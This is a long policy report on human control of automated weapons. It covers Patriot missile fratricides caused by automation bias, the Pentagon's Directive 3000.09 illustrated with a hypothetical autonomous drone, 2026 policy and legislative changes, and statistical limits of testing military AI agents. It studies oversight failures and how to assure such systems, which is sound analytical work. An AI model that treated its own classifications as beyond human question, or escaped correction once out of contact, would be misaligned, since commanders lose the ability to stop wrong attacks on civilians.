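In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that Patriot crews trusted the automation absolutely and were not taking in what their screens displayed.

Psychologists call this automation bias. Hawley defines it as over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly and accept its recommendations without thinking. The Army had encouraged it through what Hawley describes as a culture of "trusting the system without question", which grew out of Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80% in that war, but NBC News reports that congressional auditors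 later found Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds.

Automation bias explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than it explains the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had the result of an IFF check, and the lack of a reply fitted the system's classification. Without a proper network link, the crew had little other evidence to check that classification against. In the F/A-18 case, operators may have been able to find contrary evidence. Riggs reports that they could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. However, the screen showed a predicted missile impact on the battery within seconds, and intelligence officers had warned of chemical attacks around Karbala, so even a sceptical operator might have hesitated to stop the launch.

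Operators can use a veto only if they find a reason to doubt the system before it fires. In automatic mode, an operator who is still undecided at that moment has in effect agreed to the launch. Hawley calls the mode "mostly an all-or-none" arrangement, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement once it began. They could still abort an interceptor in flight, but White's aircraft was hit within seconds. The people in the control station might also die if they wrongly stopped a launch, while a wrong launch would kill someone else.

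More time does not guarantee that anyone will intervene. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

Hawley writes that US rules required "positive human control" over automated missile defences for about 20 years, but that nobody clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials could claim to meet the requirement by "having a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley argues that the system is fully automated in practice if that person lacks the training to question it.

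### Whether better training would have been enough

Hawley's last point suggests a simpler remedy, training the operators properly. The best evidence comes from two occasions when crews held their fire. On the night White died, a second F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Riggs's Army sources said the battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White saw 15 supposed missiles at once. They had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but the officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

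These crews showed that people could reject Patriot's classification. But Alpha was farther from the front and had more time, and the other battery had been warned by the previous night's death.

The official inquiries also criticized the crews' preparation. The British board thought the Tornado would probably have been saved if the crew had waited, and a US Army board called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Navy investigators similarly cited a lack of integrated training between the cruiser *Gettysburg* and its carrier group, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

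*Machine Failing* argues that crews with more experience would not have reduced the danger much, because Patriot gave them too little time and information to overrule it. It traces the problem to how the Army bought software from Raytheon. Operators gave their views only late in development, when changing the basic design was difficult and expensive.

Hawley agrees with parts of both arguments. He wants longer and harder training, but he also thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command arrangement, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". This is weaker evidence against training than it seems, because the crews had not reached their own training goals. By 2017 the Army had still not lengthened its courses substantially, so it had never properly tested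 whether much better training would work.

Better training for Patriot crews would probably have done more to prevent White's death than the deaths of the Tornado's crew. An officer who fully understood automatic mode would have known what the order "Bring your launchers to ready" would do. The Tornado case is harder, because a Patriot crew trained to wait before firing would also wait when the target was a real missile.

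### What the Army knew before the war

Testers had already found several of the faults. Hawley says a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach training courses or operating procedures. *Machine Failing* says one known risk was that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado.

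The identification equipment had a poor record too. According to a 2003 Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, it had reliably identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises in the region. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, said tests had revealed related communications problems as far back as the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed the identification system after so many bad results in training.

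The Army also assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's classification errors, but testers never checked whether they could. They concentrated on hardware and software, and relied heavily on questionnaires to judge the crews' part in the system. Hawley points out that operators who do not understand a new system "don't know what they don't know", so their opinions reveal little about how they will perform in an emergency. He had written a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence in 1992, and an Army investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

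Patriot crews saw false missile tracks shortly before the invasion. A battery in Jordan had already seen them, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait struggle with the same problem. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones. By then, pilots had some idea of the danger. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns.

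Before the war, it would have been useful for a commander to ask which failures Patriot's testers had found, what the Army had done about each one, and whether ordinary crews had ever caught such an error in the time available. Asking whether Patriot had passed its tests was less useful, because the answer could have been reassuring despite those failures.

### Changes and discipline

After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This removed the danger to friendly aircraft but left Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and Hawley says it was lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

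The British board made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination of airspace and more research into transponder failures. The senior officer who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off, and that any failure should set off a warning in the cockpit.

The US Army revised Patriot's software and increased oversight of decisions to fire. It also began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right.

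Nobody was punished for the Tornado shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. The Washington Post reported that Central Command eventually decided "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father did not want the soldiers punished either.

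The *Gettysburg*'s captain, by contrast, lost command of the ship about a month after the 2024 shootdown, according to Air Force Times. It is easier to hold a captain responsible than the many engineers, testers, trainers and commanders whose decisions over 20 years shaped what the Patriot crews did. Hawley traces the crews' failings to those people, but the two inquiries' decisions on discipline covered only the soldiers involved in the launches.

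### What has to replace the operator

Patriot's operators contributed less to safety than their power to intervene would suggest. The crew that shot down the Tornado relied on the same symbol and missing reply as the software, and an officer's order triggered the launch against White. US policy exempts some operator-supervised defensive weapons from senior review, but Patriot's record is a good reason to find out which errors an operator can catch before treating the operator as a safeguard.

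Alpha Battery's officers did make a difference by comparing the classification with the target's flight data. A weapon without an operator would need to make that comparison itself. Its software could check whether a supposed missile was moving like one and hold fire if the evidence conflicted. Engineers would have to make sure this check did not depend on the same faulty data as the classification.

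Other information could have saved the Tornado. Before the battery fired, someone knew which routes friendly aircraft would take, where the batteries were and which missiles Iraq had. A commander using an unsupervised weapon must put such knowledge into its settings and orders beforehand. The commander should also decide in advance how much weight the weapon may give to a missing IFF reply, because some transponders were bound to fail in 41,000 flights.

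People could also make corrections between engagements. Commanders changed the launch procedure after the first shootdown, though the change was a poor one, and the Air Force withdrew permission to fire after the second. Nobody can correct weapons that are already out of contact. If a commander launches 50 with the same fault, all 50 may act on it before the first report of a wrong attack comes back. Sending a few first and waiting for the results would limit the damage, but only if the commander can recover a record of what each weapon detected and attacked. The Patriot battalion had no such record because its data recorders were broken.

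## The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09: the evidence required before fielding

Testers had found several of Patriot's faults before 2003, but crews went to war with them uncorrected. Directive 3000.09 is meant to put such findings in front of senior officials before a new weapon reaches the troops. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Horowitz told reporters the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

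Suppose the US Navy wants a small jet drone, a hypothetical weapon called Petrel. A ship launches it towards an area of sea 20 by 15 nautical miles, where it searches for one class of enemy missile boat for up to 40 minutes. Its software recognises the boats from radar and camera images. The Navy expects the enemy to jam Petrel's radio and wants the drone to attack anyway.

### Which weapons need senior approval

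Petrel selects its own targets and may do so unsupervised, so the Department of Defense directive requires three officials to approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the Navy needs approval from all three again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

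For a smaller programme, formal development begins once engineers have completed a preliminary design and shown that the technology is mature enough. Fielding means operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon acquired the weapon. The Navy would therefore have to pass the second review before sending 20 Petrels to a war zone, even if it called them prototypes, but it could use them in exercises and experiments without that approval.

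Many weapons do not need senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if none of its modes is meant to work autonomously. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt if it defends a base, a crewed ship or a deployed drone against sudden or massed attacks and targets equipment, not people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming, against equipment are also exempt. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials should document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding.

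The Department of Defense widened the defensive exemption in 2023. The 2012 version covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and allowed the weapon to be somewhere other than the base it protects. The exemption rests on the assumption that an operator can stop a mistake in time, but operators of the Patriot missile system often could not.

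The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions. Today it would presumably not cover the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected a submarine.

The Navy might try to redesign Petrel as a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator would choose each boat over the radio, and the drone would select targets itself only after losing contact. It would still need senior approval, because the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that a weapon would not select new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version leaves that sentence out, so designers of an ordinary remotely piloted drone no longer have an explicit duty to rule out that behaviour. They have only the general duty to minimise failures.

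### What the officials must verify

Reviewers look mostly at designs and plans before approving development, and mostly at results before approving fielding.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training allow it |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps engagements within them, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
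| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
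| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The gaps in the last column matter for Petrel. Officials must explicitly check how the drone accounts for risks to fishing boats and ferries, but only before the drone is finished. Before fielding, that check is implicit in the requirement that the tests suit "the potential consequences of unintended engagement", which a competent reviewer would take to include sinking a ferry. A separate item would have made that risk harder to overlook.

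The directive also requires evidence that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Petrel's testers would therefore need decoys with the outline of a missile boat, civilian vessels of a similar size, and an opponent who jams the radio and changes tactics after the first few trials, not just target boats on an empty range. They would also have to look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when the parts of the system work together.

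The 2012 directive required testing and other measures to "ensure" that weapons functioned properly. Since 2023, those measures have only had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee what software will do in a war. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient, either as a maximum error rate or as a minimum number of trials. Even if it set a very low maximum error rate, a few dozen live firings could not show that a weapon met it.

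Independent scrutiny also varies. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, evaluates only weapons under that office's oversight, which include the largest programmes and any others designated for oversight. The testing requirements apply to every autonomous weapon, but the service that wants a cheap drone may be the only one checking its test results.

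### Finish, stop or ask

The directive's main operating rule is that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the 2023 revision added area and other relevant constraints, which for Petrel might include minimum visibility.

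Under the rule, Petrel may continue after losing its radio link if it can still attack a missile boat inside the box within 40 minutes. If it reaches a limit without a link, it must stop because it cannot contact an operator.

Petrel also has to detect each limit by itself. A clock is enough for the time limit. The edge of the box is harder to detect, because an enemy who jams the radio may also jam satellite navigation. The drone would then have to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error would grow over time. If that error could reach three nautical miles, engineers would have to keep Petrel three nautical miles inside every edge. The usable box would shrink to 14 by 9 nautical miles, less than half the original area. Poor visibility is even harder to detect, because the drone may depend on its camera to detect fog, and fog can blind the camera.

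The directive does not specify what the weapon should physically do when it stops. Petrel could crash into the sea, which is fairly safe in open water but much less so in a harbour. It could also fly home if it had the fuel and the ship's defences recognised it. The commander needs to know which it will do.

Limits on time and area do not prevent wrong attacks within them. If Petrel sinks a fishing boat in the 30th minute, in the middle of the box, it has not broken this rule. The limits also depend on what the commander intended, so a weapon ordered to search an entire gulf for six hours could still follow the rule.

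The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is hard to provide for any weapon out of contact. Nobody can deactivate Petrel by radio while the enemy is jamming it. The Navy could argue that the drone's own software can do it, but software that has mistaken a ferry for a missile boat won't usually detect the error. A separate onboard monitor with its own sensor would be more convincing but also more expensive.

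### How much risk is acceptable

The directive repeatedly requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", which is less strict than the lowest possible risk that the ordinary meaning of minimise suggests. The definition explicitly excludes a risk so low that the weapon never engages a target.

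There is a sound military reason for this. A Petrel that never attacks will never sink a ferry, but it will also leave the enemy's missile boats free to attack ships. Kish and colleagues' calculation for searching munitions showed the same trade-off between wrong attacks and missed targets.

The directive sets no minimum threshold for risk or reliability. The officials who approve each weapon decide what level is acceptable, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds.

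The level also depends on whether one counts the risk from a single drone or from all the drones a commander launches. Suppose there is one civilian vessel per 500 square nautical miles, and Petrel's software wrongly accepts 5% of those it examines. By the formula used earlier for the Tomahawk, a drone that searches the whole box without finding its target has about a 3% chance of attacking the wrong vessel. Officials might accept that risk for an important target. But if a commander launches 50 Petrels in such conditions and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 78%. Officials could approve the weapon based on the 3% figure without anyone calculating the 78% risk, which the commander may have to explain.

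### Duties after fielding

After approval, the Navy would still have to work with the research under secretary and the chief tester to watch for changes in Petrel's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The monitoring must also cover the data going into the system and how crews use it.

Testers must check that a software update has not weakened critical safety features, and must identify any new "operating states". Petrel's operating states might be searching, locked on and returning home. A table called the state transition matrix describes how the system can move between states. Suppose an update allows Petrel to go from "locked on" back to "searching" if its target disappears behind an island. The drone could then abandon a correctly identified missile boat and lock on to a trawler that comes round the other side. Even a change that seems this small may require a new operational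 test of the whole system.

The 2012 version was firmer, requiring tests of any change made after the first operational trials and of each new operating state. The 2023 version leaves much of this to the chief tester's direction and calls for "appropriate" testing. That avoids repeating expensive trials after trivial updates, but it makes oversight depend more on one office having the staff to decide which updates are trivial.

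The Navy must also show before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Because the software can change this quickly, the version on a ship in October may differ from the one senior officials approved in March, and a commander should ask which version the test results come from.

The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, operational environments, types of target or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The weapon then needs approval again before development and before fielding.

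Suppose the Navy approved Petrel for open sea and now wants to use it in a busy strait, with one civilian vessel per 50 square nautical miles. The software is unchanged and the error rate for each vessel is still 5%, but the chance of a wrong attack in a full search rises from 3% to about 26%. The environment is clearly different, and a new review seems justified.

The text refers to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons, so a commander in a hurry could argue that nobody has modified Petrel. Even then, the Navy would have to consider retesting it, and the regional commander would have to use it consistently with its original testing and approval. The weakness is that someone in the Navy must first notice the change and decide that it is substantial.

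### Thin guidance for commanders

Critics object that nobody has defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". The list of things to verify makes the phrase somewhat more concrete during a review, because officials can ask whether the controls are understandable and whether crews know the weapon's limitations. The list is much less useful to a commander deciding whether to launch.

Most of the directive is about designing, testing and buying weapons. It instructs commanders who use them to act with appropriate care, follow the law and the rules of engagement, and use each weapon only in ways covered by its testing and approval. It does not specify how senior an officer must be to launch Petrel, how recent the shipping information must be, or whether anyone must record the reasons for choosing that box.

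The directive assigns some of this work to others. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is responsible for doctrine on using such weapons, and the services are responsible for tactics and for certifying that operators have been trained. Rules of engagement can also specify who may authorise an attack. This division works reasonably well for weapons whose operators make further decisions after launch. With Petrel, the launch order may be the last human decision, so the lack of a common minimum is a bigger problem. Australian and American writers have proposed written authorisations to fill this gap.

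Human Rights Watch considers the directive inadequate, but wrote that it shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies and processes for these weapons. The disagreement is mostly over whether good processes are enough.

### Secret reviews and waivers

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. Before the 2023 revision, when the policy was about ten years old, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The review therefore had no record of rejecting bad weapons or approving good ones. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the review as "incredibly rigorous", which may have discouraged the services from proposing such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything they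 wanted.

Officials then became less willing to answer. At a briefing in January 2023, campaigners asked the Pentagon how it had used the process, and it told them it could not comment on specific weapons. Breaking Defense contrasted this with a clear official statement in 2019. Later in 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials still repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been, or would be, under review.

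Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy could learn from a published test report on Petrel which decoys fool it. But an enemy could do little with the number of weapons that officials have reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted, and the Pentagon's earlier admission that the number was zero did no obvious harm. Secrecy matters less to a commander who can read the classified results than to the public, which has to take the department's word after a wrong attack that somebody examined the weapon properly.

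In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the approval requirements. A waiver removes the senior review but not the separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a service could not use it to field a completely untested Petrel. The 2012 version of the directive stated explicitly that nobody could waive the legal review. In the 2023 version, that protection depends on reading two paragraphs together.

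A second opinion is most useful during an urgent wartime purchase, because everyone involved wants the weapon quickly. Congress responded with Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which covers notification of waivers under the directive. Congress also added legal reviews to an earlier provision on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Notification lets legislators ask questions about a waiver but not veto it.

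### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

Directive 3000.09 is easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days, and to review it every year afterwards because AI is changing quickly. The new version must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy on AI.

That policy could make the directive looser or stricter. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might include the requirement that three senior officials review a weapon twice. It also requires rigorous testing, and defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 2023 directive mainly requires evidence that a weapon works where the military intends to use it. If the new directive adopted the memorandum's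 definition, testers would have to try Petrel in crowded harbours even if the Navy meant to use it only on the open sea. Those tests would be valuable because drones drift and commanders misjudge traffic.

The memorandum also says that commanders remain accountable. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. But the passage is about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and it adds little about who should answer if Petrel sinks a ferry.

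A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers a rapid update could pose to American troops and their allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. NOTUS reported the following week that he had received no answer.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was still no public sign that the Pentagon had issued a new version. Vincent's report on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command describes a memo of 30 November with deadlines for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress, but does not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon could have finished one without publishing it. For now, the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine, so they can only guess what the rewrite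 changes.

### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

One proposal for the rewrite of the directive would extend it to software that runs only at headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an autonomous weapon now includes the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the explosive.

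The proposal addresses a gap in the directive. Suppose a program examines thousands of images and recommends 80 buildings, an officer approves them all in a few minutes, and ordinary guided missiles hit them. Under the current definitions, the missiles are semi-autonomous because an operator selected the targets, so they are exempt from senior review even though the program did most of the selecting. If the program is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not cover it.

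Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the US military had used AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). He explained that planners used to ask software how to attack a target, and now also ask it which targets to attack. Legislators want some control over this use of AI too.

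Calling the program a weapon would subject it to testing against deception, a legal review and a new approval whenever its algorithms changed substantially. But it would be hard to decide what else counts as a weapon, since maps, intelligence databases and translation software all influence what a force attacks. Developers may also update such programs every few weeks, and three senior officials cannot review each version. If they tried, they would have less time for weapons like Petrel.

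Another article in Just Security favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Separate rules for targeting software might achieve most of what CSIS wants without changing the meaning of "weapon". In August 2026, Just Security pointed out that autonomous weapons are only one of several military uses of AI that can affect civilians. An officer who approves 80 buildings as targets in a few minutes can be as poorly informed as one who launches Petrel into an unfamiliar strait, but the remedies differ, since the first officer could take longer to decide.

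### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons but would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

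Local reporting focused on Kelly's role. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the provision would in effect override the president's order by preventing the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. This probably overstates the effect, because the directive has never required a human to approve each attack, and making it law would not add that requirement. Making it law would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the senior review by issuing a new directive.

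Some of the committee's other requirements would go further. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A strict reading could rule out Petrel, a drone that is useful mainly because it works when nobody can reach it. But "allow for" may only mean that an operator can supervise the drone while the radio works. These requirements would be harder to meet with a missile that has no radio.

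The committee also wants weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets. After a wrong attack, investigators could then see whether Petrel mistook a ferry's outline for a missile boat's or whether someone had loaded the wrong target library. But Petrel destroys itself when it attacks, so if it can't transmit its last images through the jamming, the most important part of the record is lost. The Navy could still preserve the software version, settings and orders on the ship, and another drone might film the attack, but this evidence wouldn't fully replace what Petrel's own sensors detected.

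A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Something similar might have helped in 2003, when a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks and nobody told the units in Kuwait. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but they can easily go unnoticed when nobody is supervising the weapon. If Petrel almost attacks a trawler and then turns away, only its own records will show it, so the repository would depend heavily on drones that return.

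The text assigns the chief tester to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, a job the directive already describes. The same year's budget request proposed cutting funding for the tester's office by two-thirds.

The House draft was less ambitious. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, said it would update policies on autonomous weapons but not strengthen the requirements for human oversight and control. The full House passed its bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). On 8 December that committee's leaders released negotiated text drawing on both chambers' work.

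The bill was not yet law. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day and had not resolved all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The Senate committee's requirements for target-selection records and an incident repository will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes them. Until then, a commander who wants a record of why Petrel chose its target has to ask for one before launch.

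## What testing can prove: the 2026 proposal for AI agents in military command

Directive 3000.09 does not specify how much confidence in an autonomous weapon is "sufficient". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine the closely related question of how much confidence test results can justify in AI software for military headquarters.

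The proposal concerns AI agents, which combine an AI model with memory and tools and pursue a goal over many steps without detailed instructions. In one scenario, an agent keeps a naval task group's picture of nearby ships up to date and chooses on its own which sensors to query. In another, an agent recommends how to reassign units during a campaign. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a programme of this kind, Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

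Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, including that a system's behaviour stays stable across repeated trials and that a result remains valid until someone changes the software. They conclude that AI agents weaken all eight. They reached this conclusion by reasoning about the documents and how agents work, not by testing military agents. Classified programmes may also have better methods than the public ones.

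The paper covers command software, not narrower programs such as the ordinary image classifiers that could guide a drone or missile to its target. Much of its advice about memory and delegation therefore doesn't apply to Petrel, the hypothetical naval drone that hunts missile boats without a radio link. Its method for connecting test results to a decision does apply, and it matters even more for a weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in its performance. An officer can reject bad advice from headquarters software, but once Petrel is out of contact, its commander has only indirect control.

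### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them.

For Petrel, the claim might be that the drone will attack the wrong vessel on fewer than one flight in 100 when it flies over open sea in daylight, with no more than one civilian vessel per 500 square nautical miles. The evidence might be 300 test flights without a wrong attack. Whoever makes the claim must then argue that flights over a friendly test range, against borrowed boats, are a good guide to what Petrel will do in enemy waters.

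The paper treats this argument as the weakest part of the case for AI agents. A test programme can follow every procedure and produce accurate data without anyone checking whether the results apply to real use. Similarly, Patriot's testers never checked whether operators could catch the system's classification errors.

Richard and colleagues propose ten claims that an assurance case could include about an agent. Three concern whether testers can specify the agent's behaviour in advance, three concern whether that behaviour stays stable, and four concern what happens when several agents work together. The researchers find that documented methods can't support a broad claim about a whole system's behaviour. Narrower claims could work, though many of the methods needed to support them are still immature.

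### A declared mission envelope

The first of the ten claims limits the agent to a particular role and context, such as advising on plans for one kind of operation. The equivalent for a weapon is its operating envelope, meaning the declared places, times, target types and conditions for which the military has tested and approved it.

This approach follows the way self-driving cars are tested. The developer declares an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car should work, such as types of road, speeds and weather. The developer also lists what the car must be able to do in those conditions. Testers then sample scenarios from across the domain and measure how much of it they have covered, which they could not do if the developer had not defined it.

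Suppose Petrel's envelope includes four sea states, four levels of civilian traffic, three of visibility, three of jamming and five kinds of decoy. That makes 720 combinations, but testers can cover every pair of conditions with 20 to 25 carefully chosen scenarios. Those scenarios would expose a fault that appears whenever fog coincides with jamming, but could miss one that also requires a particular decoy. This method assumes that most faults involve only a few conditions at once, and Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated that assumption for AI agents.

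To estimate a weapon's failure rate, testers need to draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often each kind will occur in use. Scenarios chosen to find faults can't provide that estimate.

### Why war is harder to specify than driving

Car developers can describe most of a car's surroundings in advance. Richard and colleagues think military operations are hard to describe this way because the environment is contested and an adversary is trying to make the system fail. Unlike fog on a road, an enemy can adapt to the system's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that Petrel recognises missile boats by their outline can change the outline or hide the boats among fishing vessels.

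In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen doubts that weapons tested in peacetime will be robust enough for war, and thinks that test conditions could differ from real ones even more than they do for self-driving cars. Developers mostly tested those cars in sunny California and Arizona, and the cars then struggled with broken traffic lights, cyclists and informal signals between drivers. Schraagen also quotes a warning that engineers can demonstrate "almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized".

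The chapter's list of abandoned self-driving projects ends in 2022. Driverless taxis have since entered regular service in several American cities, mostly within areas their operators chose and mapped beforehand. This supports the idea of a declared envelope, but it is weaker support for using the same method against an enemy.

Petrel's envelope may be easier to describe than a self-driving car's in every respect except what the enemy will do, because an empty stretch of sea has fewer things to hit than a city street. Testers can put jamming and decoys on the list, but they have to guess which ones the enemy will use and how often.

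### How many clean trials are enough

Once testers have an envelope and a way to sample it, they can use a run of successes to put an upper bound on the weapon's failure rate. If a weapon fails on a share p of its flights, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
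|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A weapon that fails almost one time in ten could still fire perfectly thirty times in a row. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, which would take about ten months at ten trials a day. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total, assuming the software stays the same. If engineers correct the fault, the earlier trials tested a different version, and someone has to argue that those results still count.

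The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers run 100 simulated scenarios 30 times each and see no failures. If the random details make little difference within each scenario, the testers have learned roughly as much as they would from 100 trials, and the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. Richard and colleagues raise this problem for AI agents, whose early choices affect every later step. Analysts who ignore such connections can be much too sure of their results.

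Testers must also count flights rather than photographs. Petrel may examine dozens of vessels on each flight, and one mistake is enough to cause a wrong attack, so labelling ten thousand photographs correctly doesn't show that it would complete ten thousand flights without error. Even if the true rate of wrong attacks is 0.1% per flight, a commander who launches 50 drones has about a 5% chance of at least one, assuming the drones' errors are independent.

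### Conditions outside the tests

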